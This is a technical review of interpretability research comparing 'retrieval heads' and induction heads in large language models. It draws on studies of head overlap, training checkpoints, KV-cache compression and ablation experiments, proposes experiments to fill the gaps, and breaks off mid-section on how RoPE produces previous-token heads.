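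Overlap could also be measured without choosing a minimum score for induction heads. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) added up the prefix-matching scores of all the heads in OPT-66B, then removed heads, starting with those least important to a set of language tasks. The total began to fall steeply only after they had removed 40% of the heads, so the heads with high prefix-matching scores were mostly among those important to the tasks. The same method would work for retrieval heads. If the top 5% of heads by retrieval score accounted for, say, 60% of the model's total induction score, that would be strong evidence of overlap.

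### Similar depth, different heads

Researchers disagree about which layers contain induction heads, and the answer seems to depend heavily on the model. In OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues found high prefix-matching scores in a small subset of heads from layer 31 upwards, which they call the upper layers. Yin and Steinhardt found most induction heads in the early-middle layers of their 12 models, which include Llama-2-7B and several sizes of Pythia and GPT-2. Bajaj and colleagues found induction heads throughout the depth of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and note the contrast with OPT-66B.

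Exact positions of needle-test heads are available for fewer models. The eight heads that Tran and colleagues identify in Llama-3.1-8B lie between layers 5 and 27 of 32, with a median of 16. Those in Mistral-7B lie between layers 12 and 30, with a median of 18. Llama-3.1-8B is the best available case for comparing the two kinds of head, and both appear to be spread widely there. One would expect this if they were the same heads, but also from almost any two kinds of head that occur at many depths.

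Even a close match in depth wouldn't show that retrieval heads and induction heads are the same heads. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, which all read the same residual stream but can do different things with it. Different kinds of head can also end up at similar depths because similar constraints apply to them. An induction head has to come after the previous-token head it depends on, and a head that matches the meaning of a question to a passage has to come after the layers that work out that meaning. Neither is much use in a layer so late that no later layer can build on its output, unless that output alone can settle the next token.

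In Yin and Steinhardt's comparison, function-vector heads are only slightly deeper than induction heads on average, and in most of the models the two lists share no heads.

A difference in depth would be stronger evidence only if it were large. If every induction head in a model were in the first third of the layers and every retrieval head in the last third, they couldn't be the same heads. A small difference between the average layers doesn't rule out overlap. In the Mistral list, replacing just the two heads in layers 28 and 30 with heads from layer 12 would lower the average from about 19 to 15, while six of the eight heads stayed the same.

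### "Retrieval heads" in short prompts

One published correlation doesn't answer the question, though it appears to. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B completes patterns of random tokens. Each prompt has two complete examples of a rule such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, or ABB, in which it repeats the second. The model then has to supply the missing last item of a third example, and it does so correctly 95% of the time.

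Yang and colleagues describe three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" represent each token by its role in the pattern, as an A or a B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" work out which role comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token with that role in the unfinished example and copy it to the output. To identify retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues swapped the two tokens of the unfinished example and transplanted one head's output from the swapped prompt into the original. They defined a retrieval head as one whose transplanted output pushes the model toward the other token.

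These heads attend to the token that the model is about to generate, so they resemble the heads that Wu and colleagues detect. But the token is only a few positions back, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether the heads could retrieve a needle hidden in a long text. It is an open question whether the same heads would retrieve one at 50,000 tokens.

Yang and colleagues report a correlation of $r = 0.13$ between symbolic induction heads and standard induction heads, which they scored on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. The correlation does not involve their retrieval heads. They take the low value to mean that the two induction mechanisms use disjoint sets of heads. That goes too far, because a few heads could score highly on both measures even if the correlation over all the heads in a model is weak.

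They also found a correlation of 0.82 between symbolic induction scores and function-vector scores, and suggest that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. This fits reasonably well with Yin and Steinhardt's lists, since function-vector heads would then be mostly distinct from standard induction heads in Llama3-70B too. It fits less obviously with Yin and Steinhardt's percentiles, although those compare ranks rather than correlating scores, and Llama3-70B is ten times the size of the largest model they tested.

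### When the heads appear

If retrieval heads are induction heads, either the two should appear together in training, or heads that already do induction should later begin to score on the needle test. Induction heads form early. Olsson and colleagues saw them emerge in small models at the same time as a marked improvement in in-context learning, and Yin and Steinhardt found that they emerge well before function-vector heads.

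Bayram tracked retrieval heads through 45 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a single OLMo-2 training run, from 84 billion to 3,859 billion training tokens. The detector found about 100 retrieval heads for the first 2,014 billion tokens. The number then rose about 3.5-fold and stayed mostly between 300 and 449.

The first 100 or so retrieval heads may well have been induction heads, but these data can't show it because those heads were already there at the earliest checkpoint. The later rise is harder to explain by new induction heads forming, if they form early in OLMo-2 as they do in other models. Existing induction heads might have started to pass the needle test once other parts of the model got better at using the question, or the new retrieval heads might be of another kind. Induction scores for the same checkpoints would distinguish these explanations, but Bayram doesn't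 report any.

The plateau of 300 to 449 heads is 29% to 44% of all the heads in the model, compared with the 3% to 6% that Wu and colleagues found in theirs. A list that long would contain, on average, 29% to 44% of any random set of heads, so a large overlap with induction heads would prove little. The count is also unstable, falling to 112 at step 700,000 before recovering.

The final model is also puzzling, because Bayram found only 87 retrieval heads in it. Changing the detection settings moved that count between 81 and 95, far too little to explain the difference. Training after these checkpoints may have concentrated retrieval in fewer heads, or the detector may behave differently on unfinished models. It's hard to tell from only one training run.

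A head's function can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and that these scores fell as the function-vector scores rose. They never saw the opposite change. They guess that induction helps the model learn the more complex mechanism, which then replaces it. Retrieval heads could develop in a similar way, in which case the finished model would have different sets of retrieval and induction heads, even though many of the retrieval heads began as induction heads. This would count against the claim that they are the same heads, but it would explain why they are so similar.

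### What happens when the context gets longer

Wu and colleagues found high correlations between the retrieval heads of base models and those of their variants, which suggests that further training mostly leaves these heads in place. A model trained only on short texts therefore already has the retrieval heads it will use on long ones.

One would expect this if retrieval heads were induction heads, which need only short texts to form. But it isn't very specific evidence, because later training is brief compared with pretraining and probably preserves most kinds of head. Bajaj and colleagues found that instruction tuning barely changed the induction scores in Qwen2.5-7B but changed them more in Gemma-2-9B, especially in the higher layers.

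Wu and colleagues found correlations below 0.1 between model families, which they attribute to different pretraining recipes. A simpler explanation is that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 7 of layer 12 in a Llama model has no counterpart in a Qwen model. Two runs with the same recipe but different random starting weights would probably correlate poorly too. The low correlations are therefore compatible with retrieval heads working the same way in every family.

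Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi avoid this problem in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) by comparing heads only within a run. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, and then extended them with another 8 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144. To find out whether a few wide heads retrieve better than many narrow ones, they trained versions with head widths of 128, 256 and 512, keeping the total size of the attention layers the same. They counted retrieval heads before and after the extension, using Wu and colleagues' score and the usual threshold of 0.1. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is roughly the number of shared heads expected by chance.

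| Head width | Before extension | After extension | In both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 0.3 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 | 1.4 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 | 1.3 |

Nearly every retrieval head from before the extension was still one afterwards. The narrow-headed models gained three more on average, and the wider ones gained about one or none. This is much better evidence of persistence than a correlation over all heads, because it follows individual heads across a 64-fold increase in sequence length. (The models before extension did get some help: Tokui and colleagues rescaled their attention scores at test time so that they could cope with longer inputs.)

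The share of heads that are retrieval heads, usually given as about 5%, also depends on the architecture. The number of retrieval heads was similar at all three widths, but the models with wider heads have far fewer heads in total. After the extension, retrieval heads made up about 7% of the eligible heads at width 128 and about 26% at width 512. Comparing fixed percentages of heads across such models, such as the top 5% by induction score and the top 5% by retrieval score, would therefore leave out most of the retrieval heads in the widest model.

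Tokui and colleagues then repeated the extension while freezing every head's query, key, value and output matrices. Scores on RULER, a set of long-context tasks graded out of 100, still rose by 4.0 points at width 256 and 7.4 at width 512, though not at width 128. Training the attention matrices as well added only about two points at each width. So in the wider models, most of the gain came from changes elsewhere, for example in the embeddings and MLPs, which change the heads' inputs. The heads could have kept whatever matching rule they learned on short texts and received clearer information to match. But freezing the matrices doesn't guarantee that the rule stayed the same, since a head can attend to different things when its inputs change.

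These models would be a good place to look for induction heads whose window is too short to reach a needle, because three-quarters of their layers use a sliding window of 512 tokens. Tokui and colleagues looked for retrieval heads only in the remaining layers, so a fair measure of overlap would leave out any induction heads in the sliding-window layers or report them separately.

### Both scores in one training run

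No published study seems to have tracked induction scores and retrieval scores through the same training run. Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction and function-vector scores, while Bayram and Tokui et al. tracked only retrieval. Filling this gap would take fairly little work, because OLMo-2's checkpoints and Bayram's retrieval data for each of the 45 are already public. Someone would still need to compute an induction score for every head at each checkpoint.

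The jump after 2,014 billion tokens would be the most informative point at which to compare induction scores. If retrieval heads are induction heads that have become useful at long range, most of the 200 or more new retrieval heads should already have high induction scores before the jump and keep them afterwards. If they develop like the function-vector heads, their induction scores should be high before the jump and fall as retrieval improves. If they are unrelated to induction, their scores should resemble those of other heads in the same layers throughout.

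## Keeping or switching off the heads that each test selects

To find out what a model uses a set of heads for, researchers interfere with its heads and measure what the model can still do. They either restrict every head outside the set or switch the set off. Comparing two lists of heads can't show what the heads are used for, even if the lists match perfectly. The most informative experiments for comparing induction heads with retrieval heads choose heads with one test and measure the effect with the other. Such experiments are rare, and the best one comes from work on saving memory.

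### Full memory for induction heads only

While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text. Wu and colleagues put it at more than 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B. In *RazorAttention*, Tang and colleagues shrink the cache by keeping the whole text only for the top 14% of heads by induction score and the top 1% by echo score. Every other head keeps the first four tokens and either the last 4,000 tokens or the last fifth of the text, whichever is longer. For texts of more than 20,000 tokens, the model then stores about 15% + 85% × 0.2 = 32% of the usual cache.

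A truncated head loses only its access to distant text and still works normally on recent text. Truncation is therefore a cleaner test of long-range retrieval than switching the head off, which would also stop whatever the head does with recent text.

Tang and colleagues replace the tokens that each head drops with a single "compensation token". Its key $\hat k$ and value $\hat v$ are averages over the $N_d$ dropped tokens, and the head treats it as $N_d$ identical tokens. If $R$ is the set of tokens that remain, the head's output for a query $q$ is

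$$\frac{N_d\, e^{q \cdot \hat k}\, \hat v + \sum_{n \in R} e^{q \cdot k_n} v_n}{N_d\, e^{q \cdot \hat k} + \sum_{n \in R} e^{q \cdot k_n}}$$

Tang and colleagues found the compensation token critical for needle accuracy, but the model can't work out which words the needle contained from an average over thousands of values. The token may help mainly by keeping the other attention weights realistic, since without it all the attention that used to go to distant text would go to the remaining tokens.

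Their results for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat show how accuracy depends on the number of induction heads with a full cache:

| Heads with a full cache | Needle accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% echo, 5% induction | 69.54% |
| 1% echo, 8% induction | 78.40% |
| 1% echo, 11% induction | 84.55% |
| 1% echo, 14% induction | 86.59% |
| All heads | 87.05% |

At 14%, the model loses less than half a point, even though no needle or question was used to choose the heads. If retrieval heads had only average induction scores, a list of 15% of heads would have included about 15% of them, and accuracy would probably have fallen much further. This is the strongest practical evidence that retrieval heads and induction heads are related.

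Tang and colleagues also compared their selected heads with random heads, using MultiFieldQA, a set of questions about long documents, rather than needle tests. The same Qwen model scored 46.94 when every head kept its full cache and 40.81 when every head kept only the last 4,000 tokens. Restoring the full cache to the selected heads raised the score to 45.48, recovering about three-quarters of the loss, while restoring it to random heads left the score at 40.7. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters, though Tang and colleagues report only one score for random heads and don't show how much it varies between draws. They also mention a 16% drop from truncating the selected heads, but the table they cite has no row in which only those heads lose their distant tokens.

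### How much 15% of heads can show

Wu and colleagues classify about 5% of heads as retrieval heads, so the *RazorAttention* list is three times as long as theirs. Even if the longer list contains every retrieval head, at least two-thirds of its heads are not retrieval heads.

The gain between 5% and 14% also counts against simply equating retrieval heads with induction heads. If the retrieval heads were the top 5% of heads by induction score, protecting those heads should have been nearly enough. Instead, protecting the next 9% added 17 points. Many retrieval heads may have high but not outstanding induction scores, like the function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison, so the top 14% could include them even if the top 5% missed many. Another explanation is that the model also needs long-range heads that copy nothing, such as heads that identify the relevant passage. The needle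 test doesn't count those as retrieval heads, but truncating them could still make the model fail.

Tang and colleagues also don't report needle accuracy with no protected heads, so it's unclear how low it would go. Many needles lie in the recent text that every head can still read. Their share would be about 40% if the tests used lengths spread evenly up to 32,000 tokens, the model's limit, with needles at every depth. Much of the 69.54% at the top of the table therefore might not depend on the protected heads.

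The selection test also favors heads that can attend over long distances. Each token's previous occurrence is 2,500 positions back, so a head must attend over thousands of tokens to get a high induction score. Other heads that attend this far might have worked as well, even if they don't do induction. Random heads are a weak control because Tang and colleagues find that most heads attend mainly to nearby text. A better control would use heads that attend to distant tokens in ordinary text but have low induction scores.

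Llama-3-8B uses grouped-query attention with four heads per group, and Tang and colleagues treat all four as retrieval heads if any one of them qualifies. If 15% of the heads qualified and were scattered at random, about 48% of all heads would be treated as retrieval heads. A good result for such a model is therefore weaker evidence about the heads that passed the induction test themselves.

### Induction scores against other rankings

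Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, come closer to the missing control. They convert a share of the heads in Qwen3 models to a sliding window, so that these heads see only the last 1,024 tokens, and compare several ways of choosing which heads to convert. One ranking, RAZOR, comes from Tang and colleagues' method. Five others also order heads from local to global, using ideas from earlier work on attention patterns, pruning and compression. The paper's own method, also called BOSCH, tries combinations of heads and keeps those that do well on synthetic needle examples.

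The table gives average needle scores when only 12.5% of heads keep full attention.

| Selection method | 1.7B | 8B | 14B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads converted | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| BOSCH | 30.3 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| RAZOR | 21.9 | 33.9 | 46.9 | 11.6 |
| FISHER, from a pruning method | 10.8 | 29.0 | 39.9 | 11.1 |
| Best of the other four rankings | 16.5 | 13.9 | 17.9 | 10.8 |

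RAZOR is the best fixed ranking at all four sizes, though at 30B it barely differs from the others, and scores of 10 to 13 seem to be the floor. At 14B it comes within 0.3 points of BOSCH, even though BOSCH had the advantage of choosing heads by their effect on needle examples. Rankings designed to separate local from global heads do much worse, which makes it less likely that *RazorAttention* works merely by finding heads with long reach.

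RAZOR compares less well with the other rankings when more heads keep full attention. With half of the heads converted, FISHER beats it at every size. With a quarter converted, RAZOR scores 94.1 on the 8B model, the lowest of the six fixed rankings. So induction scores seem to be better at finding the few heads that matter most for retrieval than at finding the ones that matter least. This would happen if the very top of the induction ranking contained many of the most important retrieval heads, but the order lower down had little to do with retrieval.

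The absolute scores are also far below those in *RazorAttention*. With a similar share of heads at full reach, the 14B model loses more than half of its needle score, while Tang and colleagues' Qwen1.5 model loses almost none. The models differ, and the truncated heads in *RazorAttention* keep at least four times as much recent text and have a compensation token. So a list of heads that preserves nearly all retrieval under one form of truncation isn't a complete list of the heads that retrieval needs.

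RAZOR's advantage mostly disappears on the question-answering tasks of LongBench. The 1.7B model scores 19.8 with RAZOR and 12.5% of heads at full attention, compared with 23.1 when Ghaddar and colleagues convert whole layers at random. Needle tests reward copying, and heads chosen by a copying test may be less useful for questions that require more than copying.

Ghaddar and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of fixed rankings to what they call entanglement. Researchers measure a head's reach in the intact model, but its behavior can change once other heads have lost their long-range attention. The heads that BOSCH selects for conversion also vary considerably with how many it must convert. Comparisons between lists of heads therefore need caution, because different heads may matter in damaged and intact models.

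### Switching off retrieval heads

Protecting a set of heads tests whether they are enough for a task. Switching them off tests whether the model can manage without them.

Wu and colleagues masked the heads with the highest retrieval scores, then ran needle tests that they hadn't used for detection. In Llama-2-7B-80K, masking the top 20 retrieval heads cut accuracy to 63.6, compared with 94.7 when masking 20 random heads. Masking about 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5% of all heads, reduced accuracy to below 50 in three models from the Llama, Mixtral and Yi families.

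At first the model gave incomplete answers, such as mentioning Dolores Park on a sunny day but leaving out the sandwich. As more heads were masked, it invented answers such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When the unmasked model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the text.

Masking the same heads also hurt performance on tasks other than needle retrieval. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 questions about recent news articles, whose answers it couldn't have learned in training. Its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, fell to 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and 32.3 with 100. The score stayed around 55 to 57 with random heads masked, about the same as with no heads masked.

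The results for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, are less clean. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the labels on Wu and colleagues' chart give these accuracies:

| Heads masked | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| 50 | 22.1% | 34.4% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 21.3% |

Retrieval heads clearly matter more, but masking 100 random heads also halves the score. Damage to almost any part of the model can probably break a long chain of steps, so some of the loss from masking retrieval heads may be general damage. Wu and colleagues also report that masking hardly affected answers given without written steps, which they take as a sign that the model was relying on stored knowledge. For GSM8K, this comparison is weak evidence because the model solved only 2% to 3% of the problems that way to begin with. The result on MMLU,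 a multiple-choice test of knowledge, is more convincing because the model scored between 54% and 57% without written steps under every condition.

A few published examples give weak evidence that retrieval heads also work at short range. When Wu and colleagues asked a model to paraphrase one sentence about the forest of "Lunthera", it wrote "Lunthara" with 100 retrieval heads masked but spelled the name correctly with 100 random heads masked. A tokenizer would probably split an invented name into several pieces, and an induction head could help reproduce them in order. We would therefore expect spelling mistakes if the masked heads included important induction heads. But these examples are only illustrations, and masking so many heads could cause similar mistakes in other ways.

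Bayram found an even larger difference between the effects of switching off retrieval heads and random heads. Switching off the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced needle accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while switching off 87 random heads left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy only to 0.58, and switching off random heads again had no effect. Bayram used texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, with 50 samples at each length.

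The scoring may make the damage look worse than it is. An answer counts only if all five characters of the passphrase are right, so a model that gets four right scores zero. If each character had an independent 90% chance of being correct, accuracy would be $0.9^5$, or 59%, almost exactly what Bayram found for Qwen. Even if accuracy collapses completely, the model could still have some ability to copy single characters.

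Qwen may have partly succeeded because Bayram's quick detector missed some of the heads that kept retrieval going, rather than because the model depends less on retrieval heads. The quick detector and the stricter copy score agree on only a minority of Qwen's retrieval heads. Ablating the heads on the copy-score list would test this explanation.

All these experiments are compatible with retrieval heads being induction heads. A passphrase of random characters is similar to the random tokens used to measure induction scores, so removing good induction heads could plausibly destroy the ability to copy it. But a model whose retrieval heads worked some other way could fail just as completely if they were removed.

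### Switching off induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova ran the most detailed ablations of induction heads in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They gave a model labeled sequences of letters or words and asked it to label a new one. In one task, a sequence such as X H X H gets the label "Foo" and a random sequence such as Z E W F gets "Bar". The labels have no useful meaning, so the model has to learn the rule from the examples.

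They then removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary text. Setting the output to zero would also have removed any constant contribution that later layers rely on. Their random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads.

The table shows accuracy on the repetition task with ten examples, where guessing would give about 50%.

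| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Remove top 1% of induction heads | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Block only their induction pattern | 65.3 | 72.1 |
| Remove 1% random heads | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Remove top 3% of induction heads | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Block only their induction pattern | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| Remove 3% random heads | 79.7 | 84.1 |

Removing the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B, about ten heads, eliminated three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing random heads from the same layers did far less damage. The damage was also greatest where the model had to learn from examples. On SUBJ, a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, removing the top 1% eliminated 63.8% of the benefit the model got from ten examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

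The rows for blocking are the most useful for understanding what the heads do. Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In the letter tasks, they blocked attention only to labels, colons and line breaks. In the word tasks, they also blocked attention to words that had followed another word of the same category, so if "shark" had come after "grape", the heads couldn't attend to "shark" from "fig". In most cases, this did about as much damage as removing the heads, which is good evidence that the model needed them for induction, at least of a loose kind.

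In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads hurt performance more than removing those heads. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on the pattern to function. A simpler explanation may be that attention weights must add up to one. A head that can't attend to its usual target attends to something else and may write misleading information, while a head replaced by its average output adds nothing specific to the current text.

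Crosbie and Shutova never ran a needle test after their ablations, but one of the heads they removed from Llama-3-8B may also be a retrieval head. Their highest-scoring induction head, head 30 of layer 15, has the same position as one of the eight best needle-test heads that Tran and colleagues list for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A random head would have a 0.8% chance of being on that list. Head numbers are comparable only if the later model inherited its weights from the earlier one, but a head that passes both tests seems more likely than a coincidence.

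Bajaj and colleagues tested something closer to verbatim copying. They showed a model ten lists of 14 random letters. Each list was followed by a copy, except the last, which the model had to copy itself. They measured how often the model followed a letter with the one that came next in the original list. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, this probability fell from 0.98 to 0.28 when they removed 50 induction heads, and to 0.90 when they removed 50 random heads. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.97 to 0.00 when they removed induction heads, and was 1.00 when they removed random heads.

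Removing more heads made the results harder to interpret. With 100 random heads removed, Llama's probability was 0.21 and Qwen's was 0.00, so general damage was enough to explain a failure. For the base version of Llama, the results were unclear even at 25 heads, with a probability of 0.54 after removing induction heads and 0.46 after removing random ones. The differences at 50 heads in the instruction-tuned models are still good evidence.

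Bajaj and colleagues also removed heads in their experiment with a single repeated word. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, removing 100 induction heads cut the probability of the word's original successor to 0.00018, compared with 0.00589 after removing 100 random heads. But some results for larger ablations look wrong, because in all four base models the values after removing 200 and 300 random heads are identical to five decimal places. This is very unlikely if the code removed another 100 heads.

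### High scores with little causal weight

A head can have a high induction score without the model depending on it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13 billion to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, either alone or mixed with short snippets for practicing copying. In one version, each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. All versions at a given size used the same amount of computation.

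The snippets reliably increased induction activity but didn't consistently improve learning from examples. Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This did more harm than removing matched random heads, and the models trained only on ordinary text had the largest relative loss. They conclude that the snippets spread induction over more heads, so the model depended less on any particular one.

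The models have only 12 to 24 heads per layer, so the 2% cutoff is less than one head, and presumably one was removed from each layer. In layers without real induction heads, that would have been just the highest-scoring head. The models' context is also limited to 1,024 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the results hold for long-context retrieval.

Counting the heads that both tests select doesn't show how much the model's copying depends on them. If a third of a model's retrieval heads also had high induction scores, those heads could do most of the copying, or the model could copy almost as well without them.

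### The missing half of the experiment

Put together, the ablations leave an obvious gap:

| Heads switched off | Needle retrieval | Copying a random sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval heads | Severe loss (Wu and colleagues; Bayram) | No result |
| Induction heads | No result | Severe loss (Bajaj and colleagues) |

The two known results would be the same whether the model had one kind of head or two. Filling the empty cells would be more informative, because those experiments test each set of heads on the other set's task. *RazorAttention* partly fills one cell by choosing heads with an induction test and measuring needle retrieval. It shows that a large set of heads is nearly sufficient for retrieval, but doesn't show that a small set is necessary.

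Filling both cells still wouldn't be enough if the lists overlapped. If removing induction heads destroyed needle retrieval, the damage might come entirely from a few heads on both lists. Yin and Steinhardt solved this problem for function-vector heads and induction heads by skipping, when they ablated one kind, any head that also ranked near the top for the other. They found that few-shot learning depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models, and that much of the apparent importance of induction heads came from the overlap.

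Nobody seems to have published the same experiment for retrieval heads and induction heads. It would start with two lists of equal length from one model and divide them into three sets: heads on both lists, heads only on the retrieval list and heads only on the induction list. The researchers would remove each set separately and test needle retrieval and random-sequence copying every time. The main possibilities are:

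| Explanation | Remove retrieval-only heads | Remove induction-only heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate kinds of head | Only needle retrieval suffers | Only copying suffers |
| One kind of head, with lists that differ by chance or cutoff | Both tasks suffer to a similar degree | Both tasks suffer to a similar degree |
| Retrieval heads find the start of the answer and induction heads continue it | Needle retrieval suffers from the first answer token | Copying suffers, and so do later needle tokens |

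To recognize the last row, the researchers would need to measure results for the first answer token separately from results for later tokens, and give the model the correct beginning of the answer when testing the later ones.

Both tasks should also cover the same distance. If the needle is 20,000 tokens back and the first copy of the random sequence is only 50 back, heads with a short window could matter for copying but not for retrieval. Putting the haystack between the two copies of the random sequence would fix this.

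The heads on both lists also need their own test. If removing them ruins both tasks while removing the other sets does nothing, the model relies on these shared heads for both tasks, and the lists differ only in heads that hardly matter. An experiment that tested only the unshared heads would miss this. If almost every head is on both lists, the remaining sets will be too small to test.

Existing random controls can't replace this design. A "double dissociation" normally means that removing one set of heads impairs only one task and removing another set impairs only the other. Bayram uses the term for the OLMo-2 result, but removing random heads impaired nothing, so Bayram showed only half of that. The random sample was also unlikely to contain many induction heads. It took 87 of the 937 heads that weren't on the retrieval list, so it would include about 9% of any induction heads among them.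 The model could depend heavily on the other induction heads, and this control wouldn't detect it.

As with measuring overlap, a good control would match each set by size, layer and key-value group, and it would compare heads of similar strength. Once the shared heads are removed, most of the heads left in each list may be near the cutoff, and these could have little effect only because their scores are low. The researchers should therefore report results at several cutoffs. They should also check how well the model still predicts ordinary text.

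The design would also work by truncating heads' caches instead of removing heads. A team could give the full cache to only the top 5% of heads by retrieval score, then to only the top 5% by induction score, and compare needle-in-a-haystack accuracy. This would test *RazorAttention*'s selection more fairly than a comparison with random heads, and truncation would avoid most of the damage that removal does to short-range processing.

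### How backup heads can hide an effect

Even a well-designed ablation can miss a head's importance if other heads can compensate for its removal. Suppose a model has two groups of heads, and either group can find the needle without the other. Accuracy stays at 100% when one group is removed and falls to zero when both are. A researcher who removed only one group at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

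Some of this backup may already operate in the intact model. Wu and colleagues observed in their original 2024 paper that retrieval heads compensate for one another, so a model without some of them can still recover part of the needle. Other heads may change their behavior only after retrieval heads are switched off. For example, a later head might normally attend elsewhere because an earlier one has already supplied the answer, but attend to the needle when that answer is missing. The entanglement that Ghaddar and colleagues describe could include such changes.

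In the crossed experiment, backup would be most misleading if retrieval-only and induction-only heads can replace each other. Removing either set alone might barely affect needle retrieval, which would wrongly suggest that only the shared heads matter. The researchers should therefore also remove both sets together. If retrieval accuracy then drops by much more than the sum of the two separate drops, the sets back each other up on that task.

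They should also measure the probability of the correct token, because accuracy alone would miss a large drop in confidence in a model that still answers every question correctly. In Bajaj and colleagues' single-word experiment, this kind of measure detects changes in probabilities well below 1%, where the model would almost never produce the word.

Rerunning both detection tests after an ablation would show which heads had taken over. Suppose researchers switch off the top retrieval heads and the retrieval scores of some other heads rise. If those heads already had high induction scores, then induction heads can perform at least part of retrieval, even if other heads normally perform it in the intact model.

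## Do retrieval heads depend on previous-token heads?

If a retrieval head is part of an induction circuit, it should fail to find the needle when the previous-token heads that feed it stop working. To test this, a researcher has to disrupt the information that the retrieval head matches against, then measure where the head attends. Switching off the retrieval head itself can't show whether it depends on those earlier heads.

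The dependence is clear in a small model. Muşat and colleagues reduced a simplified two-layer model to three trainable parameters, one of which controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it. An induction head still formed almost exactly as it had in the full version. Large models have many other ways to get information into a head's keys, so the dependence needs to be tested in them too.

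### Testing the connection

The simplest test is to switch off all the previous-token heads and measure how much attention the retrieval head still gives to the right needle token. If the attention collapses, the retrieval head depends on them, but not necessarily through its keys. In a large model, previous-token heads probably have other functions too, so switching them off could disrupt the whole computation.

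Path patching is more precise. A researcher runs the model once normally and once without the previous-token heads, then computes the retrieval head's attention using keys from the second run and everything else from the first. Any change in its attention must then come from the keys.

Researchers can also leave the model intact and change the text. Suppose the needle contains the code 4 9 2 7 1. They could replace the 9 in the needle with a 6 but still make the model's answer begin with 4 9. A one-token induction head would no longer find the 2, because nothing in the needle matches the 9, but a head that tracks its position in the code still would.

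| Test | If the head loses the needle token | If the head still finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off previous-token heads | It depends on them, perhaps indirectly | It doesn't need them, or other heads have taken over |
| Remove their output from the head's keys only | It uses previous-token composition, as the same-circuit claim predicts | Its keys contain enough other information |
| Change the token before the needle token | It matches on that token, however the information gets there | It matches on something else |

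Removing one previous-token head might not impair a retrieval head that depends on such heads, because several of them may do the same work. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model to label an image after seeing two labeled examples. They found three previous-token heads in the first layer, each of which was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Removing only one of the three might therefore change little. The induction heads were also redundant, since accuracy was around 98% whether the researchers removed only the strongest one or kept only that one.

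The induction heads in this model also took part of their values from the first layer. Switching off a previous-token head can therefore change what an induction head copies as well as where it attends, so a fall in needle accuracy wouldn't show which change was responsible. One way to separate the two effects is to switch off the earlier heads while holding the later head's attention weights at their normal values. If accuracy recovers, the fall came from misdirected attention.

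Tang et al. and Oskin come closest to addressing this question for long texts, but neither reports any of these tests on retrieval heads. The link between retrieval heads and previous-token heads is therefore inferred from indirect evidence.

### How RoPE produces previous-token heads

A previous-token head has to attend one place back whatever the text contains. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* how RoPE makes this possible. They ran 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each and looked for heads that give, on average, at least 10% of their attention to one fixed offset. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B all have such heads at offsets below five. Most of these heads kept at least half of that attention on prompts of random tokens, so the pattern doesn't depend on meaning.

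RoPE rotates each pair of query and key dimensions by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a query at position $i$ meets a key at position $j$, each pair $\ell$ contributes a wave that depends on the distance between them:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \cos\big(\theta_\ell (i-j) + \varphi_\ell\big)$$

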